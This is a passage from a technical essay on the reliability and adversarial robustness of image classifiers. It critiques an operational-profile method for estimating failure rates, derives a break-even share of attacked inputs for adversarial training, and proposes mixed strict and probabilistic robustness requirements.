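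The demonstration of the method used points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The cells' average failure rate was 0.30%. Weighting them by the operational profile raised it to 0.49%, because errors were concentrated near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also common.

However, the network misclassified 1.80% of the test points. If these points follow the operational profile, as the method assumes its data do, the test error estimates the same quantity, and the method's answer is almost four times too low. One likely reason is that many cells contain no data. The method labels these cells by a majority vote of the network's own predictions, so it finds no errors in a cell where the network is wrong throughout.

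The stated confidence limit is also doubtful. Zhao and colleagues report a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.4899%, but their formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance, which would give a limit of about 0.88%. Either they left out the square root, or the column headed "variance" contains standard deviations.

Images have too many cells to examine them all, so Zhao and colleagues compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimated the operational profile in this smaller space and tested only the most common cells. On MNIST, weighting by the profile lowered the estimated failure rate from 10.7% to 3.7%. On CIFAR-10, weighting made little difference (23.8% and 23.4%) because the estimated profile was much flatter.

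The method assumes uniform noise and bases the size of its perturbations on the distance between classes, so the high CIFAR-10 figure does not measure robustness to an ordinary camera's noise. In their later version, Dong and colleagues used changes of up to 0.1 for CIFAR-10, or about 25 grey levels. Zhao's 2025 guide recommends deriving the size from the system's specification instead, which would make the result easier to defend.

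Both versions assume that the available data represent future use. Developers often break this assumption deliberately by collecting equal numbers of examples from each class, so that the network learns the rare classes too. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data using expert knowledge and updating the profile once the system is in use. Such an update would show that a network tested for the commuter's car was now running in the delivery van.

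### The break-even share of attacks

Dong and colleagues found a case where adversarial training may make a system less reliable. They trained an object detector to recognise five kinds of traffic sign for a small ground robot. Adversarial training reduced its mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error, from 8.5% to 16.3%, but lowered the estimated failure rate under noise of up to 25 grey levels. This fits the PRBench results, where adversarial training began to outperform uniform noise training at about that noise level.

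Whether protection against attacks is worth the lost accuracy depends on how many inputs an attacker changes. In PRBench, for example, a ResNet-18 trained with noise on CIFAR-10 misclassifies 6.7% of images under uniform noise and 100% under attack, with both limited to 8 grey levels. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 misclassifies 16.5% under noise and 53.7% under attack.

| Share of images attacked | Errors per 10,000 images, noise-trained | Errors per 10,000 images, adversarially trained |
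|---|---|---|
| 0% | 670 | 1,650 |
| 1% | 763 | 1,687 |
| 10% | 1,603 | 2,022 |
| 17.5% | 2,303 | 2,300 |
| 30% | 3,469 | 2,765 |

The two networks break even when attackers change about 17.5% of the images. In general, if robust training costs c points of accuracy under noise and gains g points under attack, the break-even share is

c / (c + g).

Here c is 9.8 and g is 46.3, so noise training makes fewer errors unless more than about one image in six is attacked. Few cameras are likely to face attacks that often.

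Better robust networks lower the break-even share. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 1.1 points less clean accuracy than the ordinary network and 73.7 points more accuracy under attack, so its break-even share is 1.5%. For a robust network of the same design as the ordinary one, the share is 3.4%. Both figures use clean accuracy instead of accuracy under noise, and the robust networks were trained on far more data than the ordinary one.

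Treating all errors as equally harmful also favours the noise-trained network, because an attacker can choose when to cause an error, such as when a car approaches a busy junction, while noise mostly causes errors at harmless times. If an error under attack does k times as much harm as another error, the break-even share becomes c / (c + kg). With k = 100, the break-even share for ResNet-18 falls from 17.5% to about 0.2%.

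The share of attacked images is not fixed either. A widely used network that is known to fail under every attack may attract attackers, so the past share can understate the future risk. But the formula includes only one benefit of the robust network, its resistance to small pixel changes. If attackers use stickers that fool both networks equally, g is zero and robust training never makes up for the accuracy it loses.

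### Combining the two standards

Engineers can require strict robustness in a small neighbourhood and probabilistic robustness in a larger one. For an input x with true label y, a mixed requirement could be:

- **Strict part:** h(x + δ) = y for every δ of size at most ε₁.
- **Probabilistic part:** P[h(x + δ) = y] ≥ 1 − ρ, for δ drawn from a distribution that extends to a larger size ε₂.

The strict part covers small disturbances that nobody has measured, such as unusual rounding or compression errors, because it holds regardless of their distribution. The probabilistic part covers stronger noise, for which strict robustness would reduce accuracy too much.

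Strict robustness has to be a separate requirement, because the strictly robust radius that Zhang and Sun derive from probabilistic robustness is only about a thousandth of a grey level for CIFAR-10 images.

In favourable cases, strict robustness to small changes also protects against much larger random noise. Suppose a network's boundary is flat, it gives equal weight to all 3,072 values of an image, and it is strictly robust to changes of up to one grey level in every value. The boundary is then at least √3,072, or about 55, grey levels away in Euclidean distance. Independent uniform noise of up to 16 levels per value moves the image towards or away from the boundary with a standard deviation of 16/√3, or about 9, levels. The boundary is therefore at least six standard deviations away, and noise pushes the image across it at most about once in a billion draws.

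If the decision depends equally on only 100 of the values, the boundary may be 10 levels away, and the same noise would cross it on 14% of draws. Engineers therefore have to test the probabilistic part too, by random sampling. The strict part needs a proof or, if no proof is available, a test with a strong attack.

Requiring robustness to every input within a small radius lowers accuracy much less than requiring it within a large one. In De Palma's experiments on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was about 10 points higher at a radius of 2/255 than at 8/255 for adversarially trained networks, and about 26 points higher for certified ones. PRBench trained the networks in its main tests at a single radius of 8/255, so those tests do not show how much a mixed requirement would reduce accuracy.

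The standard can also depend on the type of error. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a traffic-light classifier, where reading red as green endangers people and the opposite mistake mainly affects performance. An engineer could require strict robustness only against the first error and accept a stated failure rate for the second. The proof would then need to compare only two classes, and only for images of red lights. The engineer could also bias the network towards "red" in uncertain cases, though this would cause some unnecessary stops.
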